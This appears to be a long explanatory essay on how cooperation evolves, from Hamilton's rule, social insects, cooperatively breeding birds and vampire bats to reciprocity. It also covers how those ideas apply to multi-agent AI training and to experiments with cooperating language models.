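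Biologists also disagree about how much the hypothesis covers. A 2024 model by Rees-Baylis and colleagues found that mothers who underfeed some daughters could start the evolution of helping even if they mate with several males. Boomsma replied that the hypothesis had always required strict monogamy only for permanent castes, which the sweat bees in that model never evolved. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* takes a middle position based on a paper wasp, *Polistes gallicus*. In its model, eusociality can evolve with two or even three fathers if colonies grow fast enough, but only with one father at the growth rate measured in the wasp.

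### Why most monogamous animals have no workers

Monogamy removes an obstacle to helping but doesn't make helping worthwhile. Puffins are monogamous or nearly so, and no seabird is known to have helpers. Aphids are an even clearer case because they produce clones for much of the year. Relatedness within a colony can therefore be 1, yet only about 50 species have evolved a defensive caste.

The remaining conditions raise b or lower c. A nest or gall raises b because it gathers the young in one place, where a single guard can protect many of them. If starting a new nest is dangerous, a daughter who stays home gives up little, so c is low. Termites probably evolved from cockroaches that already lived this way. Their closest living relatives, the woodroaches, live as families inside the logs they eat, as *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* describes.

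A mother must also live long enough to produce at least two broods, or her first daughters will have no younger siblings to raise. *Life History and the Transitions to Eusociality in the Hymenoptera* tracked whether larvae go dormant through the bad season, which tends to keep a mother from meeting her adult daughters. Lineages lost larval dormancy before or during every transition to eusociality except one. This link may partly follow from the definition of eusociality, which requires generations of mothers and adult daughters to overlap.

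### The challenge from Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson argued that this approach was mistaken. In their view, relatedness in insect colonies results from families staying together and did not drive the evolution of eusociality. In their own model, daughters either leave to breed or stay and help their mother.

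Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, adopted that model but varied relatedness. The original version could not show the effect of relatedness because helpers were always genetically identical to their mother. Liao and colleagues let some of the young move to a random nest before deciding whether to help. The lower the relatedness, the larger the benefit of helping had to be for eusociality to evolve. At zero relatedness (r = 0), it did not evolve even when helpers multiplied the queen's birth rate by 1,000.

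Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had also described workers as robots built by the queen. Liao and colleagues compared two versions of the model, one in which the daughter's genes determine whether she helps and one in which the resident queen's genes do. Helping evolved much more easily under the queen's control, and low relatedness then made it easier still, because a queen loses little when unrelated young give up breeding. Helping can therefore evolve against the helper's genetic interests if another individual controls the behavior.

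These results settle the narrower question, because relatedness clearly affects whether workers evolve in the challengers' own model. The broader dispute is about method. The simple form of Hamilton's rule assumes that mutations have small effects and that the effects of social behavior on fitness add together, and real animals often violate both assumptions.

### Evolving robots that share food

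In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated robots, which let them set every term in it. The small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network whose 33 connection strengths served as its genes. One output determined whether the robot kept the credit for an item, worth c, or gave it up so that the seven other robots in its group split a credit of b.

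Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. The researchers set relatedness by varying the mix of clones in the groups, from eight unrelated robots to eight identical ones. They tested five levels of relatedness with each of five cost-to-benefit ratios, evolving 20 populations per combination for 500 generations. Robots with more credit were more likely to pass on their genes.

Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and almost disappeared whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing remained near its starting value of one half, and individual populations drifted widely. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and genes interacted strongly. However, Waibel and colleagues designed the costs and benefits to be additive, so the experiment did not test that assumption.

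The robots could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters. One output of a very small network produced their sharing, and nobody would attribute it to concern for the other robots. Kin selection can therefore produce helping without that motive.

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) later removed the explicit score in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. They released about 2,000 simulated agents into a world of regrowing plants, where the agents ate, reproduced and died. Offspring inherited their parent's neural network with small random changes. Agents evolved to feed their young. They did this more, and more selectively, in worlds where being fed extended an infant's life by more.

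The same team then tested how the help reached relatives. Removing the agents' ability to recognise their own offspring weakened the pattern, but placing newborns at random locations weakened it considerably more. In this world, kin selection depended more on families staying close together than on parents recognising their offspring.

### Are copies of a model kin?

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, all with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). By analogy with genes, their relatedness is 1. They resemble the cells of a body more than the members of a family. Bourke points out that a family has conflicts even when both parents are monogamous. If the queen of a colony dies, a diploid worker's relatedness would be 0.5 to her own offspring but only 0.25 to those of a sister who took over. Genetically identical cells have no such conflict, because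 whichever one reproduces passes on the same genes.

In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots evolved while paired with either clones of themselves or random partners. Those paired with clones came to help at high rates in all ten simulations, while those paired with random partners came to avoid helping.

It might seem that a model trained by playing against itself would learn to cooperate for the same reason. Usually it wouldn't. Suppose that two copies play the donation game, and write x₁ and x₂ for their probabilities of giving. The first copy's expected payoff is

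u₁ = bx₂ − cx₁.

In ordinary self-play, the update based on the first copy's experience depends on how u₁ changes with that copy's own action, with x₂ treated as part of the environment. That derivative is −c, and the corresponding derivative for the second copy is also −c. Both updates change the same weights and make giving less likely.

Because the weights are shared, x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together. Making the model slightly more generous would raise each copy's payoff in proportion to b − c, which is positive. But neither copy's update counts b, the benefit its own action gives the other, so the model learns to keep.

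Natural selection reaches a different result with clones because it compares whole genotypes. Two clones that give outscore two clones that keep, so the genes for giving spread. A training method could imitate this by having several different networks each play against a copy of itself, then selecting the one with the highest score. Ordinary self-play instead compares the actions of a single network, and keeping scores higher than giving whatever the partner does.

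Adding some of the partner's payoff to the reward also solves the problem. If the added fraction is r, the copy's reward is u₁ + ru₂, and the effect of giving is

rb − c.

This is Hamilton's rule again, with r = 1 when the reward is the sum of both payoffs. But here the designer sets r by building a social preference into the reward, regardless of how similar the networks are. Networks rewarded for their total payoff will learn to give even if they share no weights, whereas networks rewarded separately will learn to keep even if they are identical. For cooperation, copies count as kin only if training gives one copy credit for what it does for another.

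### Learners with a relatedness term

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) tested such a reward with reinforcement learning. Each of the 64 agents had a different genotype, a string of six genes, each with two possible variants. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by the fraction of their genes that matched. Agents could tell their partners apart but could not see their genes.

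The agents learned to cooperate with partners for whom h was greater than c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the added term they always defected, even though each agent also played against itself. This is what the derivation predicts.

The measure h is about 0.5 for strangers, whereas Hamilton's r would be 0, because two random genotypes in this experiment match on half their genes on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent would cooperate with 41 of the other 63, including 20 that are no more similar to it than a random genotype would be on average. The experiment confirms that learners follow the weights in their reward, but it does not show that kin selection would have produced those weights.

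Engineers can also define relatedness without genes. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces offspring with productivity, such as the rate at which an agent completes its tasks, and bases relatedness on the agents' tasks and goals. An agent then gives up some of its own progress to help another if the two are related closely enough and the other benefits enough. The cooperation is useful, but the designers have chosen in advance whom each agent should help.

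### Exploitation by outsiders

If a model is trained on summed reward with only its own copies as partners, giving always increases its reward. Training therefore doesn't reward caution, and the model can learn to give to everyone. If it later meets an outsider that keeps instead of giving, the model loses 1 and the outsider gains 3.

Copies can gain by giving to everyone even if some of their partners exploit them. Suppose a share s of a copy's partners are other copies and the rest are outsiders who always keep. Giving to everyone earns the copy sb − c on average, which beats the 0 it would earn if all the copies kept, as long as s is above c/b, or 1/3 in the running example. But the outsiders do better still. In a population that is half copies and half outsiders, with random pairing, copies average 0.5 and outsiders average 1.5. If people then adopt whichever system scores higher, the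 outsiders will replace the copies.

Including outsiders in training can prevent this, as long as the model can tell who they are and their payoffs don't count towards its reward. It can then learn to give to copies and keep when paired with others. But recognition can fail, a problem biologists have studied in "greenbeard" genes, which produce both a visible marker and a tendency to help anyone who has it. Turner explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation and Division of Labour in Insects* that "falsebeards", which display the marker but do not help, can invade. A model's name in a prompt is even easier to fake.

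In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of different language models play 20 rounds of a public goods game, telling them either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. In each round, both models received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed therefore left the contributor 0.2 points worse off and gave its partner 0.8, so contributing was worthwhile for any model that valued its partner's points more than a quarter as much as its own.

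The false label raised contributions under some instructions and lowered them under others. When both models were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if it was also told it was playing itself, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 0.4 less. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, the label raised each model's contributions by about 3 points. A stable disposition to favour copies should not have lowered contributions under the collective-welfare instructions. Most of the differences shrank to less than one point when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked the models to explain their reasoning.

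## Raising young together and depending on partners

Relatedness alone does not explain which animals help to raise others' young, because some birds and fish help unrelated group members. Whether helping benefits the helper also depends on where the animals live and how much they need each other.

Cooperative breeding is fairly common in birds and rare in mammals. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* puts it at about 15–25% of bird species and 2.5–3% of mammal species. One reason for the difference is that in mammals only mothers produce milk, which leaves less for helpers to do.

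### Staying home comes before helping

In *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience*, Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2017) classified 3,005 species of land birds by what happens once the young can feed themselves. In 55% of species, the young and their parents separate at that point. In another 31%, including the Siberian jay, the young stay with their parents for a while but don't help them breed. In 13%, they stay and help with later broods, or help at the nests of other relatives. In the last 1%, the helpers are mostly unrelated to the breeders.

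The researchers estimated how often lineages switched between these ways of life. Switches between living apart and living in families, and between living in families and helping, had estimated rates of 0.01 to 0.04. The rate of going straight from living apart to helping was only 0.002. Family-based helping includes staying at home by definition, so a link between the two was expected. But lineages could have acquired both habits together, and the low direct rate suggests that they seldom did. Helping among non-relatives mostly arose in birds that did not live in families.

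About 30% of the species whose young stay at home have helpers (13 out of every 44), so family life makes helping possible but not likely. In most family-living species without helpers, the young leave before the next breeding season, when there would be a new brood to feed. They can still benefit from having stayed, because their parents protect them from predators and give them access to food.

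Climate is linked differently to family living and to helping. Birds that live in families, with or without helpers, tend to occupy places with plentiful but variable rain and long growing seasons. When Griesser and colleagues compared family-living species with and without helpers, the only clear climatic difference was that those with helpers live where plant growth varies more within the year. They suggest that helpers prevent breeding from failing in lean times.

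### Cooperation before harsh climates

Of the bird species sampled, 28% of those in hot places with unpredictable rain breed cooperatively, compared with 7% of the others. Harsh climates might favour helping, cooperative breeders might be better able to settle in harsh climates, or another factor, such as how faithful females are to their partners, might affect both.

In *Cooperation facilitates the colonization of harsh environments*, Cornwallis, Botero and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the history of breeding systems in 4,707 bird species to find out whether cooperative breeding or life in harsh climates came first. They called a species cooperative only if at least 10% of its nests had a non-breeding helper, and 154 species met this strict definition. They also had data on climate and mating for 308 of the species. In their reconstruction, cooperative lineages moved into harsh climates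 about twice as fast as other lineages did.

The ancestors of cooperative species lived in much the same climates as the ancestors of other birds. If anything, helping evolved more readily in mild climates, at an estimated rate of 0.02 compared with 0.01 in harsh ones. But the ancestors of cooperative species were more faithful to their mates. Males from outside the group fathered chicks in an estimated 4% of their nests, compared with 20% for the ancestors of other birds.

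This order of events may also explain why some unfaithful species have helpers. In Australian magpies, 70% of nests contain chicks fathered by outside males, so many helpers are raising half-siblings at best. Cornwallis and colleagues found that cooperative lineages became less faithful more often in harsh climates than in mild ones. They propose that a helper in a harsh climate has little chance of breeding alone, so it stays even when it is less related to the brood.

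The order affects what the finding implies for AI training. If hardship produced helping, making a training environment harsher might make agents cooperate. But if cooperation came first, hardship would mainly favour agents that already cooperated, and their cooperation would need another explanation.

The evidence for this order is good but rests on few species. Only 45 of the 308 species with climate data breed cooperatively, and 21 of these counted as living in harsh climates. Griesser and colleagues seem to disagree, suggesting that variable conditions favoured the step from family life to helping. But they measured swings in plant growth within a year, whereas Cornwallis and colleagues mainly measured heat and differences in rainfall between years. The climate analysis by Griesser and colleagues also compared living species without establishing which change came first, so species with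 helpers may have spread into variable places later.

### Families and groups of strangers

Some of the disagreement about climate may come from lumping together birds that breed in families and birds that leave home and then form groups with non-relatives. Hansen Wheat, O'Connor and colleagues separated the two in *Cooperation with nonfamily as a strategy for reproducing in variable climates*. Both kinds of cooperation were more common in hotter places. But cooperation among non-relatives was more common where rainfall varied from one breeding season to the next, while family cooperation was more common where temperatures were stable.

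One possible reason is that unrelated birds can form a group as soon as they need one, while a family takes years to build up, and a run of bad seasons can scatter it or kill its members. Taiwan yuhinas, small songbirds, cooperate more with unrelated partners when heavy rain makes breeding alone harder, and their groups can dissolve when conditions improve. The comparison covers only about 40 species that breed with non-relatives, and it does not show whether the climate or the cooperation came first.

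Shen and Rubenstein (2025), in *Climate, cooperation and social evolution*, explain the difference by how a newcomer affects the residents. In some groups, the main benefit of membership is access to a good territory. A newcomer uses up food and space, so the residents lose by admitting it unless it is a relative. In other groups, the main benefit comes from what members do together, such as driving off predators or feeding chicks in a bad year. A newcomer can then benefit every resident, even if it is unrelated to them.

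To put their example in numbers, suppose a resident would raise 1 chick without the newcomer and 0.9 with it, because they share a territory. The resident should turn away a stranger. But if the newcomer is a full sibling that would raise 0.4 chicks in the group and none elsewhere, half of those, or 0.2, count toward the resident's total under Hamilton's rule. That total is then 1.1, so the resident should let the sibling in. If the newcomer's work instead lets the resident raise 1.5 chicks, the resident gains by accepting even a stranger.

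Field studies support both kinds of benefit. Seychelles warblers began to help only when their population had grown too large for every bird to get a territory. In pied kingfishers, which feed their young on fish, helpers make more difference at Lake Victoria than at Lake Naivasha, because the fish at Lake Victoria are harder to catch and less nutritious.

Fish provide a test outside birds. In *Direct benefits and evolutionary transitions to complex societies*, Dey, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) studied 69 species from one group of cichlids, most of them from Lake Tanganyika in Africa. They inferred that cooperative breeding evolved five times and was lost once. It arose more often in species that already lived in groups and in which both parents cared for the young, but they found no link to monogamy. In most of the cooperative species with genetic data, helpers are not closely related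 to the breeders. They conclude that helpers benefit directly, probably through protection from predators.

The evidence against a role for monogamy is weaker than it seems. The reconstruction gave nearly even odds that the ancestor was monogamous at four of the five origins, so it provides almost no evidence about how those ancestors mated. Only the fifth ancestor was clearly more likely to have been promiscuous. The low relatedness of helpers in living species is better evidence that direct benefits can sustain helping, although Dey and colleagues did not measure those benefits.

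### Does shared care make animals generous?

Helpers at a nest have to notice chances to feed young and take them without being asked. According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, selection for helping produces a general readiness to give, which then extends to other members of the group. Researchers test this idea by measuring prosocial giving, which means benefiting another while giving up little or nothing oneself.

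In the largest comparison, *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children. They used an apparatus that lets one animal feed the others but not itself. A board outside the cage has a handle at one end and a food bowl at the other. Pulling the handle brings the bowl within the group's reach, but the animal holding the handle is too far away to take the food, and the board slides back if it lets go.

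The animals first learned to use the board with the food next to the handle, where they could feed themselves. The researchers then moved the food to the far end for five test sessions of 70 trials. They alternated these with sessions without food to check whether the animals were pulling just to play. In groups that kept giving, they later blocked the bowl with mesh to see whether the sight of food was enough to make the animals pull. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which an animal delivered food to another member. The score counted only deliveries by animals that had pulled more in test sessions than in sessions without food.

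The amount of care that young receive from individuals other than the mother predicted these scores best, ahead of brain size, social tolerance, cooperative hunting and the strength of social bonds. One group of lion tamarins, small South American monkeys that breed cooperatively, delivered food in nearly 99% of trials in its last regular session. Human children fitted the same trend as the other primates. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* later reported that adult bonobos, which do not breed cooperatively, failed to give in the same kind of test.

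This evidence again rests on few independent origins. The cooperative breeders in the sample were humans and three species from one family of monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, so they represent two origins at most. The researchers also tested only one group for 11 of the 15 species, and groups of the same species can differ a good deal. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015) found that marmoset groups with more female helpers were less generous.

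Giving food to others unprompted also evolved separately in birds. In *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) replaced the handle with a perch on a seesaw. A bird that landed on the perch tipped food towards the others but could not reach it itself. The researchers tested nine magpies in two groups, which delivered food in 98% and 96% of trials by the end. In nearly all of these trials, the provider landed before any other bird was waiting for food. Five birds did almost all the giving. Across all nine, the difference between tests and controls was just short of statistical significance, but it became significant when the researchers repeated the test.

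The same team then compared eight species of the crow family, testing 72 birds in 11 groups (Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues, *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, 2020). Brucks, Dam and colleagues tested 39 parrots from four species, with one group per species (*Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, 2025). The table gives the share of food that birds delivered in the last two test sessions.

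| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Food delivered, by group |
|---|---|---|
| **Crow family** | | |
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98%, 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70%, 0% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | 33% |
| Common raven | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | 0%, 0% |
| **Parrots** | | |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
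| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah | No | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |

The crow-family figures include only birds that landed more often in tests than in either control, while the parrot figures include every delivery, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable.

Cooperative breeders gave a lot in both families, but so did some other species. In the crow family, the statistical link between cooperative breeding and giving came mainly from females. It held in only two of the eight analyses that each left out one species. The two groups of New Caledonian crows had only three and two birds, and one group delivered 70% of the food while the other delivered none. Siberian jays live in families but gave nothing, perhaps because they were the only birds tested in the wild.

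Among the parrots, the difference between the eclectus and the other species was not statistically significant. Two of the five eclectus parrots had also found that stepping on the perch in control sessions ended the trial, so their next chance to get food came sooner. These two made about half of their group's deliveries, so some of the apparent generosity may have been a habit of stepping on the perch. But the eclectus parrots always landed before another bird was waiting, whereas the macaws did so in only 9% of their deliveries.

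The experiments make the cooperative breeding hypothesis plausible, but they cover at most five separate origins of cooperative breeding. They also don't show why helpers help. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes how captive marmosets share up to 80% of their food in some tests and often call the young over to take it. A helper might do this because it wants the young to eat. But in some species, group members punish those that don't help, and *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that a helper's immediate motive could be to avoid punishment.

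### Having a stake in a partner

Brucks and colleagues suggest that the macaws gave so much because they are interdependent, meaning that each does better if the other does well. For example, a bird that relies on its partner to guard the nest loses that help if the partner starves.

Let s be the helper's stake, the fraction of any gain to the partner that comes back to the helper. In the donation game, sb then returns to the giver, and helping pays when

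sb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a stake of more than one third is enough. The condition looks like Hamilton's rule with s in place of r, but s measures how much the helper's own survival and reproduction depend on the partner, rather than the chance that the partner carries copies of the helper's genes, as r does. The partner doesn't have to return the help on purpose, because the helper benefits if the partner survives and keeps watching for predators to protect itself.

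The stake is hard to measure in animals. Brucks and colleagues found that parrots gave more to birds with which they often preened or shared food, which fits the idea. But they did not measure how much the macaws' survival or breeding depended on one another, and they offered dependence as an explanation after seeing the results. If researchers can assign a high stake to any species that turns out to be generous, the theory explains very little, so a real test would have to estimate the stake before measuring giving.

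### Which training tasks create a stake

An agent can depend on what its partners do without gaining anything when they are better off. This is less common in animals, because a starving partner soon stops guarding the nest. In many training environments, however, an agent with a low score can act just as well as one with a high score.

In Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt, the payoffs are 4 for a shared stag, 3 for hares and 1 for hunting the stag alone. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, joining in yields 1 + 3p on average. This exceeds the 3 from hares only if p is above 2/3, so cooperating is the better choice only when the partner is likely to cooperate too.

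Each player needs the other to catch a stag, but neither has a stake in the other's welfare, so s is 0. If a player gave up 1 point so that its partner gained 3, it would get nothing back, because a partner with more points is no more likely to join the hunt.

A small change to the game would give each player a stake in its partner's welfare. Suppose that two players regularly hunt stags together, but a player who has not eaten must miss the next round. Its partner can give up 0.5 of its own reward to feed it, and then gets a reward of 4 in the next round instead of 3. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a learner values reward one step later. If γ is above 0.5, feeding the other player increases the partner's total discounted reward. An agent trained only on its own reward could therefore learn to do it without caring about the other player.

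Designers can also create a stake by adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, describe earlier work in which Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this makes learners more likely to reach the better outcome in stag hunts. If the partner's payoff has weight w, hunting the stag pays when

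p > 2 / (3 + 3w).

The required probability falls from 2/3 when w = 0 to 1/3 when w = 1. An agent that counts its partner's payoff fully will therefore take a chance on a much less reliable partner.

Wei and colleagues used a game called *Cleanup*. Agents earn points by collecting apples, which stop growing if a nearby river becomes too polluted. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best if others clean. The researchers rewarded agents partly for the others' future rewards and partly for equality. These agents earned more in total than standard learners and divided the rewards more evenly. The researchers built in the agents' stake in each other's rewards, as designers do when they add a relatedness term.

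| Training task | Needs others to act | Gains if others do well |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | No | No |
| Human approval | Yes | Only as far as approval follows the judge's welfare |
| Checkable task done alone | No | No |
| Ordinary stag hunt | Yes, for the larger reward | No |
| *Cleanup* with separate rewards | Yes | Not directly |
| Stag hunt in which hungry partners miss a round | Yes | Yes, if the partner is hard to replace |
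| Shared team reward | Usually | Yes, because the designer says so |

*Cleanup* is a borderline case of dependence on partners. An agent that cleans but never gets any apples will eventually learn to stop cleaning, so the other agents have some reason to leave it apples. But ordinary independent learning does not credit an agent for how its generosity affects what the cleaner learns.

### When the partner can be replaced

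A stake that comes from needing a particular partner disappears if another would do just as well. Suppose a helper that loses its partner has probability q of finding an equally useful one, and loses nothing by switching. Its stake then falls from s to s(1 − q). With s = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, the helper gains 1.5(1 − q) by helping and gives up 1. Once q is above one third, it gives up more than it gains, even though the partner needs the help as much as before.

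In AI training, partners are usually easy to replace. Many environments restore every agent at the start of each episode, and random matching then gives each agent a new partner. Copies of one model are especially easy to replace because a company can start another at any time, so losing one may not harm the others. The copies have no stake in one another unless their reward depends on how the others do.

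The same reasoning applies to an AI system that needs people to run its data centres and repair its hardware, because it does worse if they can no longer work. Training that reflects this gives the system a reason to keep them able to work. That reason weakens as machines take over those jobs, and it doesn't apply to people whose work the system never needed.

A network that learned to help partners it needed will keep helping after training ends, even if its new partners are replaceable, as long as it doesn't treat replaceable partners differently. If training continues with replaceable partners, each act of helping loses the network more reward than it gains, so the habit will tend to fade, though perhaps slowly under policy-gradient training.

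## Reciprocity between partners who meet again

An animal with a stake in its partner's welfare benefits when its help leaves the partner better off. Through reciprocity, an animal can also benefit from helping because the partner will treat it better next time. This can work even if the helper has no stake in the partner's welfare, but only if the two meet again and can react to what happened before.

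Suppose that two players repeat the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and that a reward one round later counts γ times as much. (The discount factor γ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round.) If both always give, each earns

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ).

Now suppose that a player's partner will stop giving for good as soon as the player keeps. Keeping then earns 3 at once and nothing afterwards. Giving is better if 2/(1 − γ) is more than 3, which requires γ to be above 1/3. For other costs and benefits, the condition is

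γb > c,

which is Hamilton's rule with the value of the future in place of relatedness.

Players also need memory. Garrido-Merchán points out that a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation. So if a network with memory cooperates more than one without it, the cause may be what the networks can remember rather than how they learn.

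Cooperation is also easier to sustain when the players don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to give anything in that round, so neither has anything to lose by giving nothing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that a long enough game has a huge number of equilibria, a result known as the folk theorem. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium however patient the players are.

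### Three ways to respond to a partner

Three strategies come up again and again in this research. A player using tit-for-tat gives in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. A player using grim trigger gives until the partner keeps, and then never gives again. A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action if that action paid well (2 or 3) and changes it if it paid badly (0 or −1). For a player who remembers only the previous round, the strategies look like this:

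| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave | Give | Give | Give |
| Player gave, partner kept | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Player kept, partner gave | Give | Keep | Keep |
| Both kept | Keep | Keep | Give |

These strategies differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players keeps by accident, the two take turns giving and keeping from then on, and each averages 1 per round instead of 2. Two grim-trigger players never recover, and each earns 0 per round. Two win-stay lose-shift players both keep for one round and then go back to giving. However, a partner who always keeps can exploit a win-stay lose-shift player, who tries giving again every second round and so loses an average of 0.5 per round. Generous tit-for-tat players can also recover from mistakes, because they sometimes give even when the partner has just kept.

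### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Researchers sent in programs, and each program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against all the others. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries in the first tournament, and it got the highest total score. Axelrod published the result and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62, and tit-for-tat won again.

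The tournaments showed that a player can win overall without ever outscoring a partner. A tit-for-tat player never defects more often than its partner does, so it can't finish a match with the higher score. Tit-for-tat won because it scored well with many different partners, while more aggressive programs scored badly against each other.

The rankings in Axelrod's tournaments depended on which other programs entered, so the results did not show that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second. The programs also made their moves without error, so tit-for-tat avoided the long runs of retaliation that follow a mistake.

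The tournaments also did not show how reciprocity could start among players who mostly defect. Wolfe and Plotkin describe simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which players imitated more successful ones. These populations usually ended in unconditional defection. Occasionally tit-for-tat spread, which allowed generous tit-for-tat to spread, and defectors could not then invade. When Nowak and Lorens Imhof added mutation, populations cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection.

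### Food sharing in vampire bats

The best-known candidate for reciprocity in animals is the common vampire bat, which feeds only on blood and can starve after a few nights without a meal. Roost-mates often regurgitate some of their meal for a hungry bat. In the original field study, *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984), Wilkinson found that sharing depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity for the other bat to return the favour.

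Critics replied that kin selection might explain all the food sharing. Bats might mistake strangers for relatives, help everyone in the group or give food to stop others from harassing them. Carter and Wilkinson (2013) tested these ideas in *Food sharing in vampire bats* by fasting 20 captive bats one at a time over two years. The group included relatives and non-relatives, all equally familiar with one another. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if kinship made no difference. Help received in the past predicted donations better than relatedness did.

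Feeding non-relatives may also work as insurance. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, researchers fasted 14 females before, during and after a period when they stopped each female's previous donors from feeding her. According to *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates to ensure others will feed them later* (2015), females that had fed more non-relatives received more food from non-relatives when they needed it. This fits reciprocity, though females that feed many others might also attract help for other reasons.

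In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) watched bats form relationships. They caught 27 adult females at two distant sites in Panama, introduced strangers in pairs or groups of four, and later put all the bats together. Over 15 months they ran 638 trials in which they returned a fasted bat to its companions and recorded which bats groomed and fed it.

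The bats seem to test a partner with small favours before risking larger ones. A bat gives up much less by grooming another bat than by feeding it, and new grooming relationships developed in about 52% of the possible pairs, but new food sharing in only 11%. In pairs that went on to share food, the hungry bat groomed its future donor more and more often until the first donation, after which its grooming levelled off. Among former strangers, 13 pairs fed each other, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

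This testing takes time. *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (2024) compared how 35 pairs of strangers behaved in their first six hours together with their later relationships, and found that the early behaviour predicted those relationships poorly.

The experiments have not tested whether bats feed a particular partner less when it stops returning the favour, as they should if they feed partners in order to be fed. Carter and Wilkinson, in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, said that proof of reciprocity would require such a test. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had clearly shown this response within a stable, long-term bond in any animal. Close partners may overlook a missed favour or two, which makes the response hard to detect.

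### Helping over a lifetime in starlings

Superb starlings, cooperatively breeding birds of East Africa, return favours over much longer periods. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, followed nine groups in Kenya for 20 years, covering 40 breeding seasons and 410 nests. The groups contain relatives and non-relatives, and several pairs may breed at once while others help feed and guard the young.

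Of the starlings with complete records, 73% switched between breeding and helping more than once, so a breeder could later help at the nest of a bird that had once helped it. The researchers saw this in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have observed it, with an average of 272 days between the two observations. Biologists had generally assumed that helpers could not be repaid in kind, because in most species with helpers a bird helps when young and then becomes a breeder for good.

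Birds helped relatives more than non-relatives, so kin selection also contributed. After controlling for kinship, helping rates were still 169% higher in pairs that reciprocated than in pairs that did not. Help from the particular partner predicted a bird's helping better than the total help it received from its group. This counts against a general rule of "help others if the group has helped you".

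Reciprocity explains only part of the helping. The researchers found clear reciprocity among birds that had joined from other groups, but they could not separate it from kinship among males that stayed in the group where they hatched. Females that stayed never bred there, so no bird could repay them by helping at their nest. Yet 55% of the help these females gave went to non-relatives. They may have benefited from living in a larger group, since starlings in larger groups survive better.

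The study is also observational. Its measure of reciprocity records whether two birds ever helped each other, in either order, so it can't show that one bird's help caused the other's. Two birds that get along for some other reason would produce the same pattern.

### How common is reciprocity in animals?

Biologists have argued for decades about how important reciprocity is in nature. *Game theory in biology* (2023) calls the question unsettled but says researchers increasingly look for other explanations of cooperation. It cites a review that found firm evidence of reciprocity to be rare and considered mutual benefit, coercion and "pseudo-reciprocity" more important. In pseudo-reciprocity, a helper benefits from something its partner does anyway, so helping the partner is worthwhile even if the partner never returns the help.

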